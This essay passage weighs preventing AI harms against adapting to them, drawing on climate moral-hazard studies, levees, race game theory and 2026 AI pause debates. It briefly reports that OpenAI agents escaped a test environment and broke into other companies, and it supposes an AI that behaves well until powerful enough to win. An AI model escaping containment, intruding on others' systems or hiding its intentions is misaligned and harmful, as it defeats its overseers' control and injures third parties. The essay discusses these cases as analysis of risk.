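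*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) reports a similar test with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a 90-second video presenting cover crops, which protect the soil, as a way to make their own farm more resilient. Others watched a video presenting the same crops as a way to cut emissions, and the rest watched no video. The farmers then said how much they supported a national agreement to cut farm emissions. The researchers later checked who had applied for a cover-crop subsidy.

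| Group | In favour of the emissions agreement | Applied for the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 54% | 15.4% |
| Emissions video | 66% | 16.8% |
| Adaptation video | 75% | 15.6% |

The adaptation video had a small effect, raising average support by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The increase came mostly from farmers who already leaned towards the agreement, and only 369 farmers answered all the questions needed for this comparison. The difference between the two videos could be due to chance, so the increase may have come from watching any video about climate change. Farmers in each group behaved much the same afterwards.

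Other experiments had similar results. Byfuglien and colleagues describe five in four countries, and in two of the five experiments, thinking about adaptation first made people more favourable to emission cuts. An experiment with 800 British adults in 2014 found no average effect.

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a harder test because it might seem to make emission cuts unnecessary. Yet *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found that telling 2,509 Americans about it did not change their average support for cutting emissions.

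These experiments did not find that preparing to cope weakens prevention, and some found a small effect in the opposite direction. Surveys fit this result. *Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015) found in two European samples, of 616 and 309 people, that those willing to cut emissions were also willing to prepare for climate change. But this is only a correlation, and people who worry about the climate would probably support both anyway.

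The experiments measured what people said just after reading an article or watching a video, so they can't show how people feel after living behind a sea wall for 20 years. Opinion in Europe has also moved in the direction that critics of adaptation feared. Euronews (2025) reported that between 2020 and 2024, support for stopping climate change fell in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, while support for adapting to it rose. In Germany and Poland, the share who supported all actions to stop climate change fell from just under two-thirds to about half.

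The 2024 figures come from a survey of 7,819 people that Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, analysed. Bruegel's summary, *Europeans still want climate action, but don't trust governments to deliver*, says that people who turned to adaptation were not necessarily less worried about the climate, and that some had lost faith in their governments. If so, the apparent failure of prevention made adaptation more attractive, and adaptation did not cause the loss of support.

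### Do money and attention move anyway?

Politicians and companies could use adaptation as an excuse for delay even if voters still want prevention. In a University of Birmingham policy brief, Peeters accepts that public support for emission cuts does not weaken, but argues that moral hazard comes from vested interests. Emission cuts threaten fossil fuel companies, while sea walls do not. In a 2014 passage quoted by Daily Kos, the writer David Roberts similarly predicted that American conservatives who had stopped denying climate change would say that preventing it would cost too much, "so we'll just adapt".

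Whether governments use adaptation as an excuse to spend less on prevention is harder to test than public opinion, because nobody can observe what they would have spent otherwise. *Knowledge for a warmer world* (2021) notes that theoretical studies often treat prevention and adaptation as substitutes, but its patent analysis found areas where research on one also helps the other. Global emissions also grew more slowly after governments gave adaptation official standing. Neither finding rules out that adaptation took money from prevention in a particular budget. An AI safety institute that moves staff from testing models to helping hospitals will do less testing, whatever the public thinks.

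Peeters also argues that political obstacles are not a reason to give up on prevention. Rivalry between states and the temptation to leave the work to others obstruct emission cuts, but they would obstruct the alternatives too. This is a good argument against relying on something that needs worldwide agreement, such as solar geoengineering. It is weaker against measures that a city or hospital can take alone, such as building a sea wall or installing backup systems.

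### The levee effect

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low land. Once the land looks safe, people build on it, so a flood that gets past the levee does more damage. Geographers call this the levee effect.

Suppose 1,000 homes stand on a plain that floods on average once every ten years, with $20,000 of damage to each home. The average loss is $2 million a year. A levee then stops every flood except a deeper one that comes on average once every 100 years and does $50,000 of damage to each home. With the same 1,000 homes, the average loss falls to $500,000 a year. But if the number of homes grows to 5,000, the average loss rises to $2.5 million a year, and a single flood costs $250 million instead of $20 million.

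After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the US government paid for better levees, partly to allow new building. The planning researcher Raymond Burby, quoted by Beatley (2009) in *Planning for Coastal Resilience*, reports that protecting existing buildings accounted for only 21% of the benefits needed to justify the project, while the other 79% came from new development that the levees would make possible. Builders turned wetlands into housing, with help from federal flood insurance. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina put about 80% of the city under water, largely because levees failed, according to the economists Kousky and Zeckhauser. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, concludes that the government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make dangerous places safer.

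New Orleans is an extreme case. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use records. After a levee went up, urban growth on the land behind it accelerated more than in the surrounding county. The effect seems to have gradually reversed as governments regulated building on floodplains. But the researchers measured building, not flood damage, and more building is partly a benefit, since people wanted to live there.

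UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* measured flood damage in one levee district on the Mississippi. It found that the levees were useful overall, preventing $51 million of damage a year, but raised the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them. *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025) found that the size of the levee effect also varies widely with how households behave. Some studies find that households buy less flood insurance once they have a levee, which suggests that people take less care when the protection is real and lasting.

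Something similar could happen with AI. If a hospital's defences stop nearly every attack, its managers may connect more machines to the network and stop training staff to work on paper. Successful attacks would then be rarer but more harmful. The hospital can avoid the added harm by limiting what depends on the network, much as a city can limit building behind a levee.

Prevention can also create false security. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on AI models to a dam that could burst if a single breakthrough made training cheaper. The damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences. This happened in Hong Kong, where many older people were still unvaccinated when the attempt to eliminate Covid failed.

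### Could safety work make the eventual disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne apply similar reasoning to AI safety as a whole in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

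Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome for the world.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

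It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. The philosophers present this conclusion as a puzzle and ask readers who reject it to say which premise is false.

The third premise is plausible for some safety work. Training models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers also made them easier to sell, which brought in money for more powerful models. It is less plausible for other measures. Cappelen and his co-authors exempt door locks and sterile surgical instruments, because these do not increase the danger. Air filters and offline backups seem to qualify for the same exemption, since neither helps anyone build a more powerful AI.

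The second premise is doubtful because a bigger first failure can still mean less harm overall. In the paper's own counterexample, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack far bigger, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the loss of the village might have alarmed the town into protecting itself. Preventing a small AI disaster would therefore make things worse only if the disaster would have changed what people did next, for example by leading them to stop.

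Much depends on the first premise, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose that without safety measures, a small accident kills 10,000 people and has probability s of stopping the development of more powerful AI. If development continues, a later failure kills ten million. Safety measures would prevent the small accident and have probability r of preventing the later failure. Expected deaths are 10,000 + (1 − s) × 10 million without the measures and (1 − r) × 10 million with them. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether s or r is larger.

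If the later failure is certain unless development stops, safety measures have no chance of averting it. Even a 1% chance that the accident stops development would then save 100,000 lives on average, while the accident would kill 10,000 people. But if safety measures have a 5% chance of averting the later failure, allowing the accident is better only if it has more than about a 5% chance of stopping development. The argument for allowing the accident therefore depends on the premise that failure is certain, which excludes the main benefit of safety work.

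The case for that premise is that safety has to be nearly perfect, while the people and devices it depends on are fallible. But fallibility alone doesn't make failure certain. A constant 10% risk each year makes an eventual failure almost certain, but if the risk starts at 10% and halves each year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that human reliability has a ceiling, so the risk cannot keep halving. That may be true while AI keeps getting more powerful, but people could also use safety measures to gain time and then stop making it more powerful.

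They also discuss adaptation, which they call mitigation and compare to a net under the climber. They accept that ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs are useful, but warn that adaptation might delay failures or make their timing more variable. Suppose damage equals the square of the year in which failure happens. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average, although the average year is the same. The arithmetic is correct, but they give little reason to think that a stock of respirators would affect when an AI system fails.

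### Would an accident serve as a warning?

In a related paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing accidents may leave the public complacent and make a ban on dangerous AI research less likely. They suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred agree that a ban may be necessary but reject this way of getting one.

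They think it is probably unethical to allow serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt the plan would work. After a small accident, companies could blame a glitch and say they can fix it, and after a near-extinction it might be too late to act. A dangerous AI system might also give no warning at all, behaving well until it was powerful enough to win. Each of these possibilities makes s smaller in the arithmetic above.

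They also point out that campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident would struggle to use it convincingly. But Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal to let AI replace workers quickly, so that angry workers demand a ban, has some of the same faults. It also allows harm for an uncertain benefit, and they admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power.

People can learn from accidents without allowing them on purpose. A duty to report near misses would provide some of the same warning with much less harm.

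### Who pays for adaptation?

Adaptation often moves costs from those who create a risk to those exposed to it. For example, if a factory doesn't pay to filter its waste, residents of the town downstream may have to pay to clean their drinking water.

The people exposed to climate harm are often also poorer. The anthropologist Peter Sutoris argues in Undark that relying solely on adaptation puts the burden on the communities that did least to cause the problem. A reader objected that nobody proposes adaptation alone. The criticism is fair, but even with governments pursuing both prevention and adaptation, poorer countries still have far less adaptation funding than they need.

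Adaptation can also push the danger itself onto others. *Flood teleconnections from levees undermine disaster resilience* describes how levees can raise water levels elsewhere and increase the risk in unprotected communities. Better computer security at large companies could similarly lead criminals to attack small ones instead.

Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience partly because it "does not impose costs on AI companies". They think restrictions on releasing models burden the wrong people, because the criminal who misuses a general-purpose tool, not the company that made it, is responsible for the harm. Restrictions also take the tool away from everyone who would have used it well.

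But resilience still costs money. If 5,000 hospitals each spend an extra $200,000 a year defending themselves against AI-assisted attacks, together they pay $1 billion a year. The opposing view is that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost (the polluter-pays principle). A developer decides what to release and earns the revenue, so it will take too little care if hospitals bear the consequences. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that economists often consider this kind of moral hazard a sound reason for regulation. The campaign for secure-by-design software is based on the same idea.

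However, developers share the responsibility with others. Criminals choose to attack, and some victims left old weaknesses unrepaired for years. The public also benefits from AI models, including models that find security flaws. These are good reasons to share the cost, but not to exempt developers from it.

### Liability, levies and public funding

| Remedy | Who pays | When the money arrives | Does it encourage developers to take care? |
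|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer or user whom a court holds responsible | After the harm | Yes, if victims can prove their case and the company can pay |
| Levy | All developers above a certain size, and partly their customers | Before the harm | Only if safer companies pay less |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Before or after | No |

Liability, which Buterin also favours, gives the strongest reason to be careful when harm is moderate and easy to trace, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records. It works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a model could do $100 billion of damage, its developer has $10 billion, and victims have an even chance of winning in court. If the disaster happens, the developer can expect to lose $5 billion, a twentieth of the damage. Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims, if insurers could price the risk. Neither liability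 nor insurance helps much when a foreign developer is beyond the court's reach.

A levy raises money in time to build defences. A 1% levy on $50 billion of yearly revenue would raise $500 million a year, half of what the 5,000 hospitals need. But a careless company would pay the same rate as a careful one unless regulators could measure how risky each company's models are. A levy on revenue would also collect little from a developer that gives away its models' weights. Voluntary contributions, such as OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to defenders, have a similar purpose, but the company decides how much to give and what to spend it on.

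Public money can reach a rural hospital quickly, regardless of who caused the danger. But the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that publicly funded flood protection and relief hide the true cost of living in dangerous places, so people invest more there and the next disaster costs more. Similarly, if taxpayers always paid for the damage from AI, developers would have less reason to delay a risky release, and their customers would have less reason to limit what they hand over to AI.

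Governments can reduce this problem by attaching conditions to funding. A hospital could receive money for new equipment only if it keeps offline backups and practises working without its network. These defences have to be ready before an attack, but a lawsuit can begin only afterwards, so governments would need a levy or taxes to fund them. They could keep developers liable to discourage carelessness, and use taxes to cover what developers cannot or will not pay.

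## Is it too early to say that AI risks cannot be prevented?

Plans for adapting to AI often assume that dangerous AI will arrive and spread whatever anyone does. That may be premature fatalism, which means deciding that a harm is unpreventable before anyone has seriously tried to prevent it or shown that trying fails. People can raise this objection without believing that prevention will work, as long as they think nobody has shown that it won't.

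### What people mean by "infeasible"

People sometimes conclude that a risk cannot be prevented before anyone has tried to prevent it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people worried about AI had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating too many people. Both projects are extremely ambitious, and she thought people were judging them by different standards.

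Others who say AI risks cannot be prevented mean that prevention is too hard at present. In July 2026, staff at AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development. In the same passage, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they ask for those tools. Solar power and memory-safe programming languages became practical because people kept working on them.

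Calling prevention "infeasible" can also mean only that it would be incomplete or temporary. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to reason in absolutes. They may count a delay as no delay if it can't last forever, and call a rule worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. But a delay of a few years can be very valuable if people use it to build defences.

Some of those who call a technology unstoppable also profit from it. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) points out that AI companies make money from adoption, so they gain if everyone thinks it is inevitable. He compares AI to smartphones, which seemed permanent until American school districts began to ban them. The bans show that people can reverse a habit, but they are weak evidence that people can stop a technology's development, since companies kept making phones. Buterin, in an essay that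 Nick R.J. (2025) quotes in *More on Inevitability*, thinks people mostly use claims of inevitability to justify what they have already decided to do for money or power.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that powerful AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that companies can build it safely. These are mostly reasons why a pause would be undesirable, and somebody who doesn't want a pause has little reason to find out whether one is feasible. The claim that a pause is infeasible may still be true, but this motive is a reason to ask for evidence.

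*AI pause will likely backfire* argues separately that an effective global pause is unlikely and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. The second argument, if correct, counts against a global pause even if governments could achieve one.

### How the belief can make itself true

Grace uses a simple game to show when it makes sense to race. Two laboratories, A and B, each have ten units of value, and each decides whether to build a powerful AI, which uses up one unit. If either builds, the AI has a 50% chance of destroying everything both laboratories have. If they survive, a laboratory that built alone takes the other's ten units. The table gives the average result for A, then for B.

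| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A does better by stopping if it expects B to stop, but loses less by building if it expects B to build. Both laboratories would prefer that neither builds, but each should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will. Two laboratories that each believe the other is 75% likely to stop will therefore both build, confirming each other's distrust.

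With these payoffs, a laboratory's belief about what the other will do matters only if the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, each laboratory gains by building regardless of what the other does, and above it, neither should ever build. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at only 5–10%. But in the game, destruction is only ten times as bad as the cost of building, which she admits is unrealistic. If each laboratory would lose 100 units from destruction, belief decides the outcome even at a 10% risk.

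A company may also count destruction as a smaller loss than society would, because most of the people harmed would be neither its owners nor its staff. It could then think it should race, even though everyone else would be better off if both companies stopped.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous. Leaders who think they are in a race may cut corners on safety and see cooperation with a rival as weakness. In the game, a speech claiming that a rival will never stop does harm if it raises a laboratory's estimate of that chance from 10% to 30%, even if the rival would have stopped.

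Such beliefs can be badly wrong. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, far fewer than the United States, but the American build-up went ahead.

### Should one company stop first?

In the autumn of 2026, AI safety writers argued over "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters want people at AI companies to stop dangerous work at once and warn the public, without waiting for rivals to stop too. The blogger Scott Alexander objected because he wanted to keep open a plan in which the most careful companies get as far ahead as they can, then pause to make their AI safe before others catch up.

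Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is functionally the same as less careful people's proposal to speed up because "we are the good guys". Every laboratory can believe that about itself. But Alexander's first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, supports stopping unilaterally but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear. The two sides disagree mainly about what a company should do when it can't be sure that others will stop.

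The case against one company stopping alone is that its rivals would continue. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety measures are expensive, so companies need a lead over their competitors to afford them. If the leaders paused, he argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. His argument is strong against a long pause by one company, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models.

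This argument is weaker against a pause that the company can end. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that a company could stop work on new capabilities, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody followed. In the game, suppose A is sure that B will build unless it sees A stop. If A stops for good, it loses four units if B carries on and gains six if B follows, so stopping is worthwhile only if B is more than 40% likely to follow. If A can resume quickly and lose only 0.4 units, a chance of about 6% is enough.

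Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because each company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies are not used to doing.

A mutual pause avoids much of the problem, but opponents often argue as if one side would be pausing alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this in a dialogue where the supporter keeps proposing that America and China both pause, and the opponent keeps asking what happens when China doesn't. The supporter accepts that China might refuse to agree, or agree and then cheat. These objections are serious, but they are reasons to negotiate and find ways to check compliance, not proof that an agreement is impossible. Grace adds that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is well placed to propose that both slow down.

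Slowing down may be right even when a rival is certain to race. In another of Grace's models, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival does no safety work, and a laboratory that puts all its effort into safety is certain to lose the race. Grace still finds that the laboratory should put all its effort into safety, because the rival benefits from half of that work. If this halves the chance of doom to 3.5%, the reduction is worth more than an even chance of winning a race with unsafe AI. The result depends on the rival using the safety research, and could change if the rival's values were much worse.

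### When pessimists were wrong, and when they were right

In 1965 the microbiologist René Dubos predicted that disease eradication programmes would end up as curiosities on library shelves. A year later, governments approved the budget for an intensified campaign against smallpox by only two votes. The disease was then infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. Health workers discovered that they could stop it without vaccinating everyone, by finding cases quickly and vaccinating the people around them. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977.

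In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Earlier that year, the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had reportedly suggested relying on hats, sunglasses and sun cream instead, which would have been pure adaptation. Countries later strengthened the treaty and have cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

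Kennedy said in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. There were four then and there are nine today. South Africa also built six bombs and then dismantled them. Prevention therefore slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Kennedy used his forecast to argue for a treaty banning nuclear tests, not as a reason for fatalism, and warnings like his may have helped prevent the outcome he feared.

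Grace lists technologies that countries have held back even without a worldwide treaty, such as human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. The list is partly guesswork, and not all the restraint was wise. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, bacteria that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But the list suggests that restraining AI would not be unprecedented.

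Restraint has also failed. The United States banned the production and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Economists estimate that drinking first fell to about a third of its pre-ban level, then rose to 60–70% of that level as smugglers and illegal bars became better organised. The ban prevented some drinking, but it also enriched criminals, corrupted police forces and led people to drink poisonous substitutes.

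The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, so other governments had no reliable way to find out.

| | Few actors? | Visible violations? | Substitute? | Physical bottleneck? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | No | Yes, a rash | None needed, since nobody wanted the disease | Yes, the virus lived only in people | Eradicated |
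| CFCs | Yes, a few large manufacturers | Yes, in air samples | Yes, other chemicals | Yes, chemical plants | Almost eliminated |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Often, from tests and large plants | Partly, an ally's protection | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Slow spread |
| Soviet germ weapons | Yes | Rarely | Partly, nuclear weapons | No | Secret violation |
| Alcohol in the US | No | Often not | Not for most drinkers | No, sugar and yeast are enough | Abandoned |

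In the successful cases, people could usually detect violations, and there was something physical to control. For example, in 2018 scientists found from air measurements that somebody was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Having few actors helps, but it did not stop the Soviet programme, and smallpox eradication succeeded even though it involved dozens of countries. Five cases can't establish a rule, especially since people remember great successes better than failed campaigns.

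### Is frontier AI more like nuclear weapons or alcohol?

Frontier AI has few developers. In the essay on inevitability that Nick R.J. quotes, Buterin argues that a small number of people and businesses make most of the progress, so it would noticeably slow if one of them stopped. Having so few developers also makes an agreement easier to negotiate than it would be among thousands, although the number who can reach any given level of capability keeps growing.

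Violations are only partly visible. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. A better training method is even harder to detect because it is only an idea and some code. Inspectors inside the companies could see much more, and Amodei wants every frontier company to have outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. But these inspectors would not uncover a secret government project in another country.

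Existing models are a partial substitute for new ones. People could keep using them during a pause on training, which would preserve most of the benefits they already get from AI. But developers would lose the profits they expect from better models, whereas CFC makers could sell the replacements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors would also resist a pause.

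Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no physical bottleneck. This is true of published models, but frontier training still depends on advanced chips that only a few factories can make. Controlling frontier development is therefore more like controlling nuclear weapons, while controlling a published model is more like controlling alcohol.

It is therefore too early to say that nobody can slow frontier AI, although capabilities already in open-weight models can no longer be kept from spreading.

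### What companies and governments did in 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that by late 2025, more than 50,000 people had signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In 2026, AI companies also began to ask for help in slowing down. Axios reports that in June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause.

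More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the July letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a pause possible, but did not ask for a pause itself.

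Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. If that is right, assurances that others will stop are useless unless somebody can punish cheating. If the companies are in the middle range of Grace's game, credible assurances could be enough. The letter shows that many people in the industry want to slow down if others will, but it doesn't prove which of these situations the companies are in.

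OpenAI also showed that a company can stop training for a while. Altman said it had paused training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training in August. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

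These pauses were short, and OpenAI chose when to end them. They show that halting is technically possible, but not that a company would stop for a year while its competitors continued. Altman said on a podcast that companies may have to slow down so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Such a slowdown would use prevention to gain time for adaptation.

Amodei set out his own plan on 30 November. He wants a law requiring a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can follow. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks,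 and said this had helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

Olle Häggström, who thinks AI companies should stop unilaterally, had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's new essay, he wrote that he should have said slowing to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if losing control is six generations of models away, the 14-day waits would gain at most 84 days, assuming no progress happens during them.

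In practice the gain could be even smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose the newest model doubles the speed of research and the previous one makes it 1.8 times as fast. In 14 days with the previous model, researchers would do as much as in 12.6 days with the newest one, so the wait would delay them by less than a day and a half. A 90-day wait would delay them by nine days.

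The wait has more effect when each model is much better than the last. If the new model made research five times as fast and the old one only twice, a 90-day wait would delay progress by 54 days, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by only about eight. Amodei's proposal would therefore do little to slow today's research, but it could be useful if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

Other critics question whether Amodei should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture",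 meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Commitments and binding limits

A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, so rivals have little reason to rely on it. A binding limit restrains each company and gives it reason to trust that the others are restrained too. In the two-laboratory game, this assurance can be enough to make stopping the best choice.

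The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. Six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could make violations easier to detect, but the companies have not agreed to slow down.

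Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The table compares the other two with what companies did in 2026.

| Measure | Who can enforce it? | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
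| July staff letter | Nobody | No, it asks for the means to do so |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | For days or weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Slightly |
| White House accord | Nobody, it is voluntary | No |
| MONITOR Act | The US government, if it passes | Perhaps, since developers would need approval before releasing advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The US government, if it passes | Yes, if officials use the power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

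Requiring approval before release would do little to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a speed limit and would put government evaluators inside companies. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it would not by itself bind developers in China.

In 2026, several of the people best placed to slow AI down asked for help in doing so, which makes it harder to call restraint unthinkable. But nobody has given up much, so this doesn't yet show that rivals can restrain each other, and serious prevention at the frontier is still largely untried.

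### The opposite mistake

Communities can also count on prevention too early. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria, relying mainly on insecticide. The campaign saved many lives and freed many countries from the disease, but mosquitoes became resistant, and in 1969 the WHO gave up the worldwide goal. Governments had expected eradication to succeed, so they had let research and specialist training decline. Countries that still had malaria then had fewer experts and few new tools for managing it. Hong Kong made a similar mistake with COVID-19 vaccination.

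People who hope for an AI treaty could do the same. If Congress took a year to pass the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not apply for two and a half years, while open-weight models could match today's best hacking tools within months. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, investing in resilience is the urgent priority. They are right about misuse, and would be even if negotiations were going well.

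Preparing for failure can take money and staff from prevention, but different people often do the two kinds of work. A hospital technician who sets up offline backups would not otherwise be negotiating with China over AI. The backups will still protect the hospital against ordinary criminals if governments later agree to slow AI down. If the hospital waits for the talks to end and they fail, it may not have time to set up backups.
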